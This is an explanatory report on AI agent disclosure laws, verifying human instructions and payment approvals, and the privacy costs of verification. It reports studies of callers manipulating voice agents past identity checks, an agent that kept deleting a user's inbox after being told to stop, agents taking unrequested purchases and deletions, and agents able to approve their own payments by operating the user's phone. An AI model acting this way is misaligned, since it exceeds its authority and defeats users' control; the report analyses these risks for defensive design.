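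The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The product is an AI system. An ordinary out-of-office reply is not.
2. The provider intends it to interact, with information or actions going both ways. A spam filter doesn't do this.
3. The interaction is direct. If a customer service worker uses AI to help her write to a customer, the customer is interacting with her.
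4. The other party is a human being and not another program.

Because of the third condition, a job applicant who reads out an AI's answers does not trigger the duty. A company can't avoid the duty just by giving an employee the power to step in. The employee has to review the AI's replies properly and send them herself.

Providers don't have to inform people when the AI's nature is obvious to someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Commission reads this exception as covering only cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant for professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not. The exception also doesn't apply if the public, including children or elderly people, may use the system. Providers are separately exempt for systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent, and for systems used only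 for scientific research.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small company with a turnover of €10 million could face one of up to €300,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them.

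The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) is dated 20 July, less than two weeks before Article 50 took effect, and postpones formal adoption until the translations are ready. By 5 November, the Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), listed the text as adopted and available in 23 languages.

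### What an agent has to say

According to the guidelines, an AI agent must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it is acting for. The naming requirement has a weaker legal basis, because Article 50 mentions only disclosure that the agent is artificial. The Commission derives the naming requirement from the need to show who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

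On the phone, the agent should say at the start that it is an AI, for example, "This is an AI-powered assistant". It is not enough to play a tone, use a vague word like "assistant", put a notice in the terms and conditions, or add a watermark that only software can detect. One clear notice is usually sufficient, but longer or riskier conversations, such as those involving health or financial advice, may need reminders. The agent must also say it is an AI if someone asks or seems confused.

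The agent has to identify itself more often to the person who gives it instructions than to others. It must do so in every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. The guidelines mention notices at key steps only for this person, but anyone else on a call should still get a notice at the start and reminders in longer or riskier conversations.

When providers can't predict whom an agent will meet, they must design it to disclose that it is AI wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter a human.

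The guidelines cover authentication only briefly. They give the example of agents that disclose their identity "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner", and mention that the EU's digital identity wallets could store signed statements of an agent's identity and authorisations. An agent that speaks the notice without verifying its identity still complies.

### Marks and labels in live calls

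Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic audio, video, images and text in a form that software can read, and to provide a way to detect such content. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Live calls may be exempt from this rule. A provider can omit the mark if marking is not technically feasible, nobody records or passes on the content, and the people exposed to it know that AI generated it. The Commission's examples are video games and virtual reality, so it is unclear whether phone calls qualify. A call that the clinic records presumably would not qualify.

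Deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system, have a separate duty to label deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include a realistic person who could exist but doesn't. It also counts a lifelike avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff as a deepfake. If a finance chief sends a lifelike avatar of himself to a meeting, his company would therefore probably have to label it.

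People must be able to see or hear the label without special software by the time they first encounter the deepfake. If some people are likely to miss the beginning, such as latecomers to a meeting, the deployer should repeat the label where possible.

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, from 10 June 2026, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the marking and labelling rules. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board have assessed the code as adequate. Companies that don't sign it must show that they comply another way, and may receive more requests for information. The code does not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

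Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes doesn't have to label anything, even a deepfake she posts on social media. This exclusion doesn't apply if she regularly makes money from the activity, and it never releases the provider from its own duties.

Assistive technology that turns a disabled person's own words into speech needs no mark, even in a voice customised for her. Live translation is harder to classify. A service might translate a supplier's Italian into English and speak it in a copy of her voice. The guidelines exempt translations of text from marking but require a mark on realistic speech in a specific person's voice.

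### Artificial voices under US telephone law

The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that this term includes AI-generated voices. The FCC (2024) announced the ruling under the headline "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal". The headline overstates the ruling, because callers who have consent may use AI-generated voices.

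According to *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI*, callers who use AI voices must get the called party's consent unless an exemption applies, identify who is responsible for the call, and offer certain ways to opt out. They don't have to say that the voice is AI.

In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of each call (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would cover only outgoing calls, so a company whose AI answers the phone would not have to disclose it. No final rule appears to have followed. The agency's later robocall proposals have dealt with other matters, such as phone companies that "are not doing enough to vet their customers" (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*).

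The 2024 ruling could cause problems for people who use synthetic speech. It applies even if a live person controls the artificial voice to make it seem that she is speaking, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). This stops a call centre from avoiding the rules by having an employee control the voice, but it could also cover someone who can't speak and types her words into a device. The FCC's proposal would have exempted calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent and identification rules if the calls contained no unsolicited advertising. That exemption seems to have stalled along with the rest of the proposal.

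Some states have their own disclosure laws. California's bot law, passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as passed in 2024, required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a customer asked.

### The clinic call under both systems

If the clinic is in the EU, the company behind Rosa's assistant has to make it say something like "I am an AI system calling for Rosa". "Hello, I'm Rosa's assistant" would not be enough, because the receptionist might think a human is calling. If the receptionist transfers the call to a nurse, the assistant has to tell the nurse as well. Rosa has no labelling duty because she is moving her own appointment.

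The rules differ more when the clinic uses AI or when Rosa speaks through a device:

| Situation | EU AI Act | US federal telephone rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's agent phones the clinic | It must say that it is an AI and is calling for Rosa | The caller must identify who is responsible, and may need consent |
| The clinic's agent phones Rosa | It must say that it is an AI and is calling for the clinic | The clinic must identify itself, and needs consent unless an exemption applies |
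| Rosa phones and the clinic's AI answers | It must say that it is an AI | No duty to disclose |
| Rosa phones, using a speech device | No duty to disclose or mark | The rules on artificial voices may apply |

An impostor's agent could recite the EU notice word for word, so the receptionist still has to check with Rosa before moving the appointment.

### Does disclosure help?

One reason to require AI to identify itself is that people often can't recognise it on their own, as the Turing tests showed. The argument also depends on the assumptions that most AI callers will obey, that listeners will use the notice, and that they won't become too trusting when they hear none.

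Fraudsters will not obey disclosure laws, even when the laws apply to them. Under the Commission's definition, regular financial gain makes an activity professional, so a habitual fraudster who fakes a finance chief on video is technically required to label the fake. But lawful agents presumably make far more calls than fraudulent ones, and their providers risk losing reputation and revenue if they don't comply.

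The duty might also make fraud slightly harder, because providers have to ensure that people are informed no matter who uses the system. In the DeepSpeak study, researchers could simply tell agents with commercial avatars to present themselves as human. If providers prevent customers from doing this, a fraudster will have to find other software, which won't be hard. Complete open-source AI systems have to comply with Article 50, but the Act does not impose the duty on people who publish separate components that he could assemble himself.

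A notice that a caller is AI can help people take precautions. If a receptionist knows that software is calling to change a date, she can repeat the new date and ask for written confirmation. She might also hang up, so even honest companies have a reason not to disclose their use of AI if their competitors don't. A legal duty to disclose removes the advantage of staying quiet. However, people may stop paying attention to the notices, a problem the Commission calls "banner blindness".

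Excessive trust in callers who give no notice is a more serious problem. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 calls come from AI agents that sound human, and that a fraudster runs one of the 200. If no agent discloses that it is AI, a call has a 20% chance of coming from an AI and a 0.1% chance of coming from the fraudster's agent. If the 199 honest agents announce themselves, only one of the remaining 801 calls comes from an AI, so a listener who hears no notice has good reason to think that the caller is human. But that one AI is the fraudster's, and the chance of encountering it has risen slightly, from 0.1% to about 0.12%, so the listener would be wrong to relax.

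Supporters of disclosure can reply that a legal duty lets a regulator punish the failure to inform people without proving that anyone intended to deceive them or that they lost money. This is useful against an established company that passes its AI sales agents off as people, but much less useful against a criminal whom the police can't find. The duty is worth having for lawful calls, but organisations should teach their staff that a caller who gives no notice may still be an AI.

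### Should AI be able to pass as a person?

Disclosure laws allow AI to look and sound human as long as people know it is AI. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks companies should not build AI that people can't distinguish from a person. In Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), he responds to the live video model Griffin and predicts more scams, exploitation of lonely people and a general loss of trust. He accepts that some humanlike behaviour may be unavoidable or even helpful, but can't think of a situation that justifies making an avatar indistinguishable from a person.

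Seth recalls a company's plan to let German schoolchildren question Holocaust survivors after the survivors had died. He had no objection to playing recorded answers. But if the company generated new answers, as it proposed, nobody could know whether the survivor would have said them, even if they were labeled "AI-generated".

Others want a legal ban on AI that passes for human. In 2023 the philosopher Daniel Dennett called for laws against creating and passing on "counterfeit people", according to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. Marcus, in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, considers such a law more urgent now. Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* argues that robots should look and sound like robots. A recognisably artificial voice would have an advantage over a spoken notice, because people who joined the call late or forgot the notice could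 still tell that they were hearing an AI.

The best objection to requiring synthetic voices to sound robotic is that a voice doesn't show whether a person is behind it. Someone who has lost her speech may want a natural synthetic voice, and such a rule would lead people to mistake her for an AI agent. Lawmakers could exempt her and restrict only AI agents, but natural synthetic voices would then remain available to fraudsters, and a natural voice would still not prove that the caller was human.

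This reply is a good argument against a general ban on lifelike voices, but not against Seth's objection to agents that pass as people. Rosa's assistant can move an appointment in a clear, pleasant voice that nobody would mistake for a human's. Its provider would lose little by giving it such a voice, and the nurse who picks up halfway through the call would know at once that she was talking to software.

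## Checking that a human gave an instruction or approval

Disclosure laws protect the people an AI agent talks to. The agent's user also needs to keep control of it by giving it instructions and approving or refusing what it proposes. Both depend on authentication. An impostor can direct an agent that can't distinguish them from its user, and an agent can approve its own payments if the bank can't tell whether a person approved them.

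### Taking orders by voice or chat

Suppose Rosa's assistant gets a call in her voice, telling it to send her medical letters to a new address. The voice is weak evidence, because anyone with a recording of her can clone it. An open chat session isn't much better, because it shows only that somebody logged in as Rosa earlier. A colleague might have typed the latest message on her unlocked laptop. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) lets a logged-in person or agent propose a payment, but never treats the login as permission to make it.

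Genuine instructions can also be unclear. South gives the example of a user who uploads a scanned invoice with a spoken command, leaving the agent to work out what she has authorised.

*Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) tested how well voice agents resist manipulative callers. The agents were built on seven AI models and worked for a bank's call centre, an IT helpdesk and a logistics company. Another AI model called them, posing as, for example, an impatient customer or an insider. When the agents could read customer records directly, callers got past the identity check in 9% to 18% of attempts, depending on the model. When the agents could only send queries to the database, the rate was zero for every model, probably because a caller can't talk an agent into revealing or misjudging a record it never sees.

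Even with database access restricted, callers persuaded agents to exceed their powers, for instance by approving a higher credit limit, in 3% to 15% of attempts. The models are no longer current, so the exact rates matter less than the difference between restricting access to data and preventing unauthorized actions. Ordinary software should check who is calling and enforce what that person may do. For the request about her letters, Rosa's assistant could send a prompt to her phone, which she would confirm with a key stored there. It could answer a question about the weather without checking anything.

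An order to stop should need less proof than an order to act, because a false "stop" usually causes only a delay. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. Authentication would not have helped, because the orders came from the right person and the agent did not obey them. She needed a control outside the agent, such as a way to cut off its access to the mailbox.

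### Approving one payment, step by step

For the approval request, suppose Rosa's assistant has found a roofer who wants a £480 deposit by Friday.

1. The assistant sends Rosa's bank the roofer's name and account number, the amount and the deadline.
2. The bank adds a fresh random number *r* and an expiry time. It sends everything to an app on Rosa's phone that the assistant can't control, and the app displays the details.
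3. Rosa reads them and confirms with her face, a fingerprint or a hardware key. This allows the phone to use her secret key.
4. The phone computes *h* = H(payee, account, amount, deadline, *r*, expiry) and returns *s* = Sign(secret key, *h*).
5. The bank recomputes *h* from the payment it is about to make. If the signature passes, the approval has not expired and nobody has used *r* before, the bank marks *r* as used and pays.

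The roofer's bank could check the signature too, but the two banks would have to share one record of used numbers. Otherwise each might accept the same approval once.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes twelve attacks on approvals and groups them by where the approval fails: in what the person sees, what her device signs, or what the system does afterwards. Each part of Rosa's approval prevents a different failure:

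| Missing part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Payment details in the hash | Someone changes the account number after Rosa approves |
| Trusted screen | Rosa sees a £20 grocery order while her phone signs the deposit |
| Face, fingerprint or hardware key | Anyone holding her unlocked phone can approve |
| Fresh number | An old approval also works for a second, identical payment |
| Expiry time | An unused approval still works months later, after she has dismissed the roofer |
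| Record of used numbers | Two copies of the approval produce two payments |

The screen also has to show everything that matters. One design in *Approve What, Exactly?* ties the approval to every detail but displays only the payee and the amount. With this design, Rosa might approve a £480 deposit without knowing that the payment repeats every month.

### When the agent can operate the approving device

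These steps assume that the assistant can't operate Rosa's phone. If it can, it might tap "confirm" itself, or cover the bank's app with a false window and get Rosa to touch the fingerprint sensor for the wrong payment. A hardware key without a screen doesn't solve this, because it can't show her what she is signing. The payment details have to appear somewhere the assistant can't alter them, such as on a second phone or a hardware key with its own display.

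*I-HITL* (2026) identifies a weakness in software for approving agents' actions with World ID. The World app displays a description that the agent wrote, and the proof is not tied to that description.

Rosa might also deliberately give the agent control of the approving device because she is tired of answering prompts. The bank would then receive valid signatures for payments she had never seen. A company that requires an employee's approval has the same problem if the employee automates it.

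*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes using two separate markers in the signed record. One means the agent acted within limits its user had already set, and the other means a human approved the specific action. The second marker must come with the human's own signature, made with an ordinary passkey. A bank could then accept the first marker for a small bill but require the second for a large one.

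### Provable Authority and signed payment mandates

Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services. Their protocol, Provable Authority, checks that a signature matches the payment and that the signer has the power to approve it. In their example, a company's finance director, Jane, may approve payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver for those above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-service suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

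- The agent pays a $3,800 invoice from an approved supplier without asking anyone.
- Two $4,000 requests arrive together when only $5,000 of the month's allowance is left. The system reserves money for one before considering the other, so only one goes through.
- The agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier. Jane and a second approver must both sign the same hash. If anyone then changes the account number, the hash changes and both approvals lapse.

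The $50,000 approval doesn't raise the agent's own limits. After all the checks, the system issues a credential that works for one payment and expires within minutes.

This would have helped in the finance officer case. A fraudster with a copy of the finance chief's face can order a transfer on video, but he can't produce the chief's signature on it. He would have to trick the real finance chief into approving the payment. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge their protocol can't prevent this deception, or collusion between approvers. They describe a design and give no test results.

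Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed statements called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a *checkout mandate*, which shows the shop that the agent may buy specific items, and a *payment mandate*, which shows the companies handling the money that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout, so nobody can attach them to a different one.

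If the user is present, she approves the final basket. If she isn't, she signs *open* mandates in advance, which contain the agent's public key and limits such as a budget. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for a particular purchase, and the companies involved check them against her limits. In both cases, the screen where she consents must run on ordinary software, without an AI model.

AP2 has two weak points. In one version, described in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the company that provides the agent signs in place of the user, so the shop has to trust that company's word that she agreed. AP2 also forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule offers little protection because it relies on the agent to follow it, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes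 checking for such reuse at the time of payment.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way to show the companies involved in a payment what the consumer authorised.

### Does a verified approval keep people in control?

Andrew Shikiar runs the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that commerce by AI agents needs cryptographic proof of human authorisation and its limits. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean*, similarly calls for checks that link a deliberate approval to a specific action. It is a short step from there to the claim that verified approval keeps people in control, but that claim needs four premises:

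1. *The agent can't act without approval.* This depends on what else the agent can reach. If it has Rosa's banking password, it may be able to skip the approval.
2. *The right person gave the approval.* A fingerprint or passkey is good evidence of this, as long as she hasn't handed over the device.
3. *The approval covers the action that follows.* The hash and the single check ensure this.
4. *The person understood the request and would have refused a bad one.* No signature can show this.

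Evidence on the fourth premise is discouraging. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, traditionally asked users before running commands, and they approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

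That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. If two people, each with the overall 13.6% refusal rate, had to approve every command and erred independently, they would still stop only about 25% of the dangerous ones (1 − 0.864²).

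Anthropic used these results to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss because the stakes stayed the same throughout. However, testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

Users report similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

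Unclear approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but didn't make its effect clear.

Yan's results suggest that plain language isn't enough to stop people from approving actions they didn't ask for, even though a payment request is easier to understand than a computer command. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these extra actions.

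Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Still, about a third of them approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that nobody had asked the agent to delete.

A signed approval may even leave the user worse off than an unsigned one. AP2's records are meant to give a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction", so that nobody can later deny their part in it. This protects shops from customers who lie about what they approved. But a customer who tapped "approve" on her fiftieth request of the day will also find it harder to dispute the payment.

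### Every action, or limits in advance

South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, too many to consider each one carefully. The main alternative is to set limits in advance. Yan compared approving every action with two other arrangements. In one, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. In the other, users chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

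| | User approves every action | AI model checks first | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per user | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The users' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people put off deciding what to allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. An "ask" rule isn't really a limit, whereas the 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions without anyone having to pay attention. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect, because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group alone.

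A spending cap works like a "never" rule. Jane's purchasing agent can't spend more than $25,000 a month on its own authority, however badly it behaves. If Jane instead approved each payment herself and missed 40% of the bad ones, she would lose an average of $32,000 to 20 bad payments of $4,000, and more if there were more attempts. The monthly cap is essential because an agent with only a $5,000 limit per payment could split a large bill into smaller payments.

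Spending caps don't control what an agent buys. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes. A non-refundable fare might fit the budget and still be a mistake. The Legal Context Protocol records the terms an agent accepts and stops higher-risk choices until a person approves them.

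The best arrangement is probably firm limits for routine payments and human approval for new payees, large sums and anything hard to reverse. People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. However, none of these studies tested rare approvals involving the participants' own money. Software also shouldn't loosen the limits just because a user keeps saying yes. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

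An automated check can reduce the number of requests further, and Anthropic made this the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. The check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. If the check allows an action without asking a person, the record should not list that action as human-approved.

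### Agents in meetings and negotiations

An agent may also speak for a user who isn't there. *Speak for Me* (2026) tested such agents on 137 recorded meetings. A new design cut the rate at which the agent stayed silent from 51.4% to 2.5% and raised the rate at which it earned credit for its contributions from 26.1% to 52.2%. The test measured whether the agent had something useful to say. Because the meetings were recordings, nobody could object to what the agent said or rely on it, so the test didn't measure whether the agent was entitled to say it.

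Anyone in the meeting should be able to pause the agent, since a pause does little harm, but only its principal should be able to change its instructions. If a voice that sounds like the principal's joins the call and tells the agent to accept an offer, the agent should ask her to confirm on her phone. The host should also have a mute button, because groups will disagree about how much an agent should talk. In a small trial of *Jarvis* (2026), an agent that joins group conversations, 14 of 23 participants thought it spoke up about the right amount, five thought it spoke up too much and four too little.

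An agent should not promise more than its user could. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes an office agent that can't change a promise to a customer on the sales team's behalf and has to refer the decision to people with the authority to make it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) warns about agents that say "A colleague will call you back" when they have no way to pass on the task. If an agent can send the colleague a message, it should promise only to send the message. If the other side offers terms beyond the agent's limits, the agent should say that its user has to approve them.

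Proof of an agent's authority may also reveal its user's negotiating position. Suppose Rosa lets her assistant agree to any price up to £6,000 for the full roof repair. If it shows the roofer her signed limit at the start, he has little reason to accept £5,000. AP2 reduces this problem for purchases, because the agent presents its mandates only after the shop has fixed the price. The budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to the companies handling the payment. In a spoken negotiation, the assistant could first show only that it is allowed to negotiate for Rosa, and she could then sign the agreed price herself.

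The user needs a record of what the agent and the others said, which instructions and limits applied at the time, and who approved any exception. The agent's own summary isn't enough. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% of the 115 respondents had doubts about what agents claimed to be doing. A recording from the meeting service would be better evidence, and both sides should get a copy of the agreed terms. Provable Authority never alters a finished record, but adds any correction as a new entry linked to the old one. If Rosa and the roofer disagree about the price, they can see what the assistant originally agreed to and who changed it.

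## What verification costs in privacy

The signed record of Rosa's deal with the roofer also shows that her roof leaks and when she was negotiating. Verification can harm a caller in five different ways. Take someone who phones an addiction helpline:

- Identification: she gives no name, but the proof she presents reveals it.
- Tracking: nobody learns her name, but the helpline and a pharmacy can tell that the same person called both.
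- Loss of biometric data: a thief copies a scan of her face or iris, which she can't change as she would a password.
- Exposure of contacts: a record shows whom she talks to, which affects those people too.
- Exclusion: she has no passport, or refuses a scan, and the helpline won't take her call.

### Who learns what

The table's entries follow from how each method works, assuming that an eavesdropper can watch the connection but can't break encryption. Ordinary phone calls offer less protection, because someone inside a carrier's network can listen in.

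| Method | Issuer | Call platform or carrier | Other party | Eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number signing | Which carriers may sign, but not who calls whom | Both numbers, the time and the attestation level | The number, and sometimes a name and a reason | Inside a carrier's network, both numbers and the conversation |
| Contact keys | No separate issuer, because the app's provider lists the keys | Which key belongs to which account, and often who contacts whom | That this is the same account as before | That someone is using the app, and when |
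| Media provenance | Which products or organisations may sign | The signed record, unless encryption hides it | The device or software, any edits and perhaps the location | Nothing from an encrypted call, but the whole record if somebody posts a copy |
| Personhood credential | Who enrolled, but not where she uses the credential | Her pseudonym there, alongside her account details | That the caller holds a credential | That a call took place |
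| Face matching | Her face and, for World ID, her irises, at least during enrolment | The result, her account and usually her video | The result and her face | That a call took place |
| Agent ID with delegation | Who uses which agent, and perhaps where | Both numbers, and any tokens sent unencrypted | The agent, its operator, its principal and what she allowed | On an ordinary phone call, everything the agent says |

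Some of these leaks are easy to miss. If a clinic asks Rosa's identity provider whether her assistant's permission is still valid, the provider learns which clinic she uses. The clinic could avoid this by downloading the full list of cancelled permissions and searching it locally. A source who sends a journalist a signed recording may also reveal the model of her phone and where she made the recording.

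Contacts are hardest to protect in systems based on vouching, because the issuer has to know who vouched for whom.

### How an anonymous proof leaks

Ana's personhood credential gives her unrelated pseudonyms at the dating app and the meeting service. But if she makes video calls on both, each service receives her face and voice. Face recognition software could match the two recordings without breaking any cryptography. On a phone call, her carrier can look up the customer behind the number.

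Withholding the number may not help much. Suppose a whistleblower proves only that she is one of *N* credential holders. If fractions *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ of them share three traits that the listener notices, and the traits are independent, the number of people who fit is about:

*N* × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × *f*₃

World ID has about 18 million holders. If 1 in 500 has a caller's accent, 1 in 20 sounds about her age and 1 in 1,000 could know what she knows about a company's accounts, about two holders match all three. These fractions are invented. The company could narrow the search much faster by starting with its own staff list.

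The issuer of a credential can also help identify its holder. A credential from British Columbia suggests that the holder lives there, and one from an issuer with 40 members narrows the holder to at most 40 people.

An anonymous proof of being human protects a person's privacy more in text chat than on a call, especially if she also hides her network address. On a call, it can still work if she disguises her voice, because it doesn't depend on how she sounds. A voice detector might flag the disguise as fake, and a face match would require her to show her face.

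### What an agent reveals about its principal

Rosa can phone a clinic and ask whether it treats a particular illness without giving her name. If her assistant opens with "I am an AI system calling for Rosa", the clinic links her to the illness before she has decided to become a patient. A shop that learns who is asking could look up what she paid last time and quote a higher price. Taken literally, the European Commission's guidelines on naming the principal would stop the assistant from making anonymous enquiries that Rosa could make herself.

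It would be better for the agent to say at once that it is an AI, but name its principal only when the task requires it. The agent can ask about opening hours or prices without naming anyone, but it usually has to say who a booking is for. To move an existing appointment, the agent could present a token that the clinic issued for it, so no outside identity provider would need to know about the appointment.

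Leaving out the name doesn't prevent tracking. If the assistant showed delegation tokens with the same hash of Rosa's ID token to a clinic and a pharmacy, the two organizations could match their records of her. Her identity provider could prevent this by issuing a different ID token for each recipient.

The company that runs the assistant may learn more than the clinic, the shop or the roofer, because it handles her calls to all three. In October 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, advised people to set "clear limits" for AI agents, avoid giving them permanent authorisations, and review their memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). An expiry date on an authorisation limits how long an agent can collect information, but doesn't remove what it has already stored.

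### Regulators and World's iris scans

World's legal disputes in Europe depend on whether an iris code, a string of numbers that software calculates from a picture of the iris, is personal data. The company told the Bavarian regulator that its codes are not linked to names and that outsiders can't recreate them without its special cameras and its algorithm. It also said the codes show only that someone is a unique human, not who they are.

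The regulators have the better argument. The AEPD points out that the code is used to check whether a person has registered before, so it seems to meet the legal definition of biometric data. To turn away someone who has already enrolled, a system has to recognise her, even if it doesn't have her name.

**Bavaria's** regulator, BayLDA, leads for the EU because World's European base is there. It announced its decision in *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). In the full text (BayLDA, 2025), it reprimands the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It also orders the foundation to delete codes collected up to 13 December 2024, obtain explicit consent for storing and comparing codes, and let users erase theirs. Failure to carry out any of the main orders would cost the foundation €50,000.

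The orders take effect only once the decision is final. The company said it would appeal, and no outcome appears to have been published. Its chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, said the decision concerned processes it had discontinued, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*. World now splits each code into three encrypted pieces and deletes the original. BayLDA had not yet been able to verify this change, so its orders cover both the whole codes and the pieces.

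The right to erasure conflicts with the limit of one credential per person. If Ana deletes her iris code, the system can't detect that she has enrolled before, and she could get a second World ID. The company argued that this would defeat the purpose of the system. Deletion would help a banned user return, but having to visit an Orb each time would slow mass abuse.

**Spain** ordered a temporary halt in March 2024. AEPD's *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional* cites large-scale processing of personal data, especially minors' data. The National Court refused an urgent request to lift the order, putting data protection ahead of the company's mainly economic interest (Audiencia Nacional (2024)). When the order lapsed, the company made a binding promise not to resume before the end of the year or Bavaria's final decision, according to the Polish regulator UODO's notice *Worldcoin zobowiązuje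 się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii* (2025).

In January 2026 the company told the AEPD that it would reopen in Barcelona the next month. It said that data leaving the Orb was now anonymous, and that it would reward users with services and subscriptions instead of cryptocurrency. The AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) warned that the plan might break EU law. The company's impact assessment had not settled whether the scans were necessary and proportionate, and the agency could not find their legal basis in the privacy policy. The agency also doubted that users fully controlled the data on their phones, since they could access it only through the company's app.

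The warning, dated 13 February, is neither a fine nor a finding of a violation, as PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* notes. Three days later the agency said the relaunch had been postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

In Austria, the digital rights group epicenter.works asked the regulator in October 2025 to consider urgent measures against Worldcoin (*Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin“*, 2025). No decision appears to have followed.

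**The Philippines** ordered the company to stop all processing of personal data there. BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations* lists the grounds as consent obtained through undue influence, lack of transparency, excessive collection of biometric data and a risk of irreparable injury. Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by global identity platform* dates the order to 23 September 2025 and reports that the regulator stressed that people can't replace a compromised biometric. According to Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025), the company's local operator said it does not store, sell or buy biometric data, and the company planned to ask for reconsideration.

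Torpey describes two further cases. In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there because it had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent.

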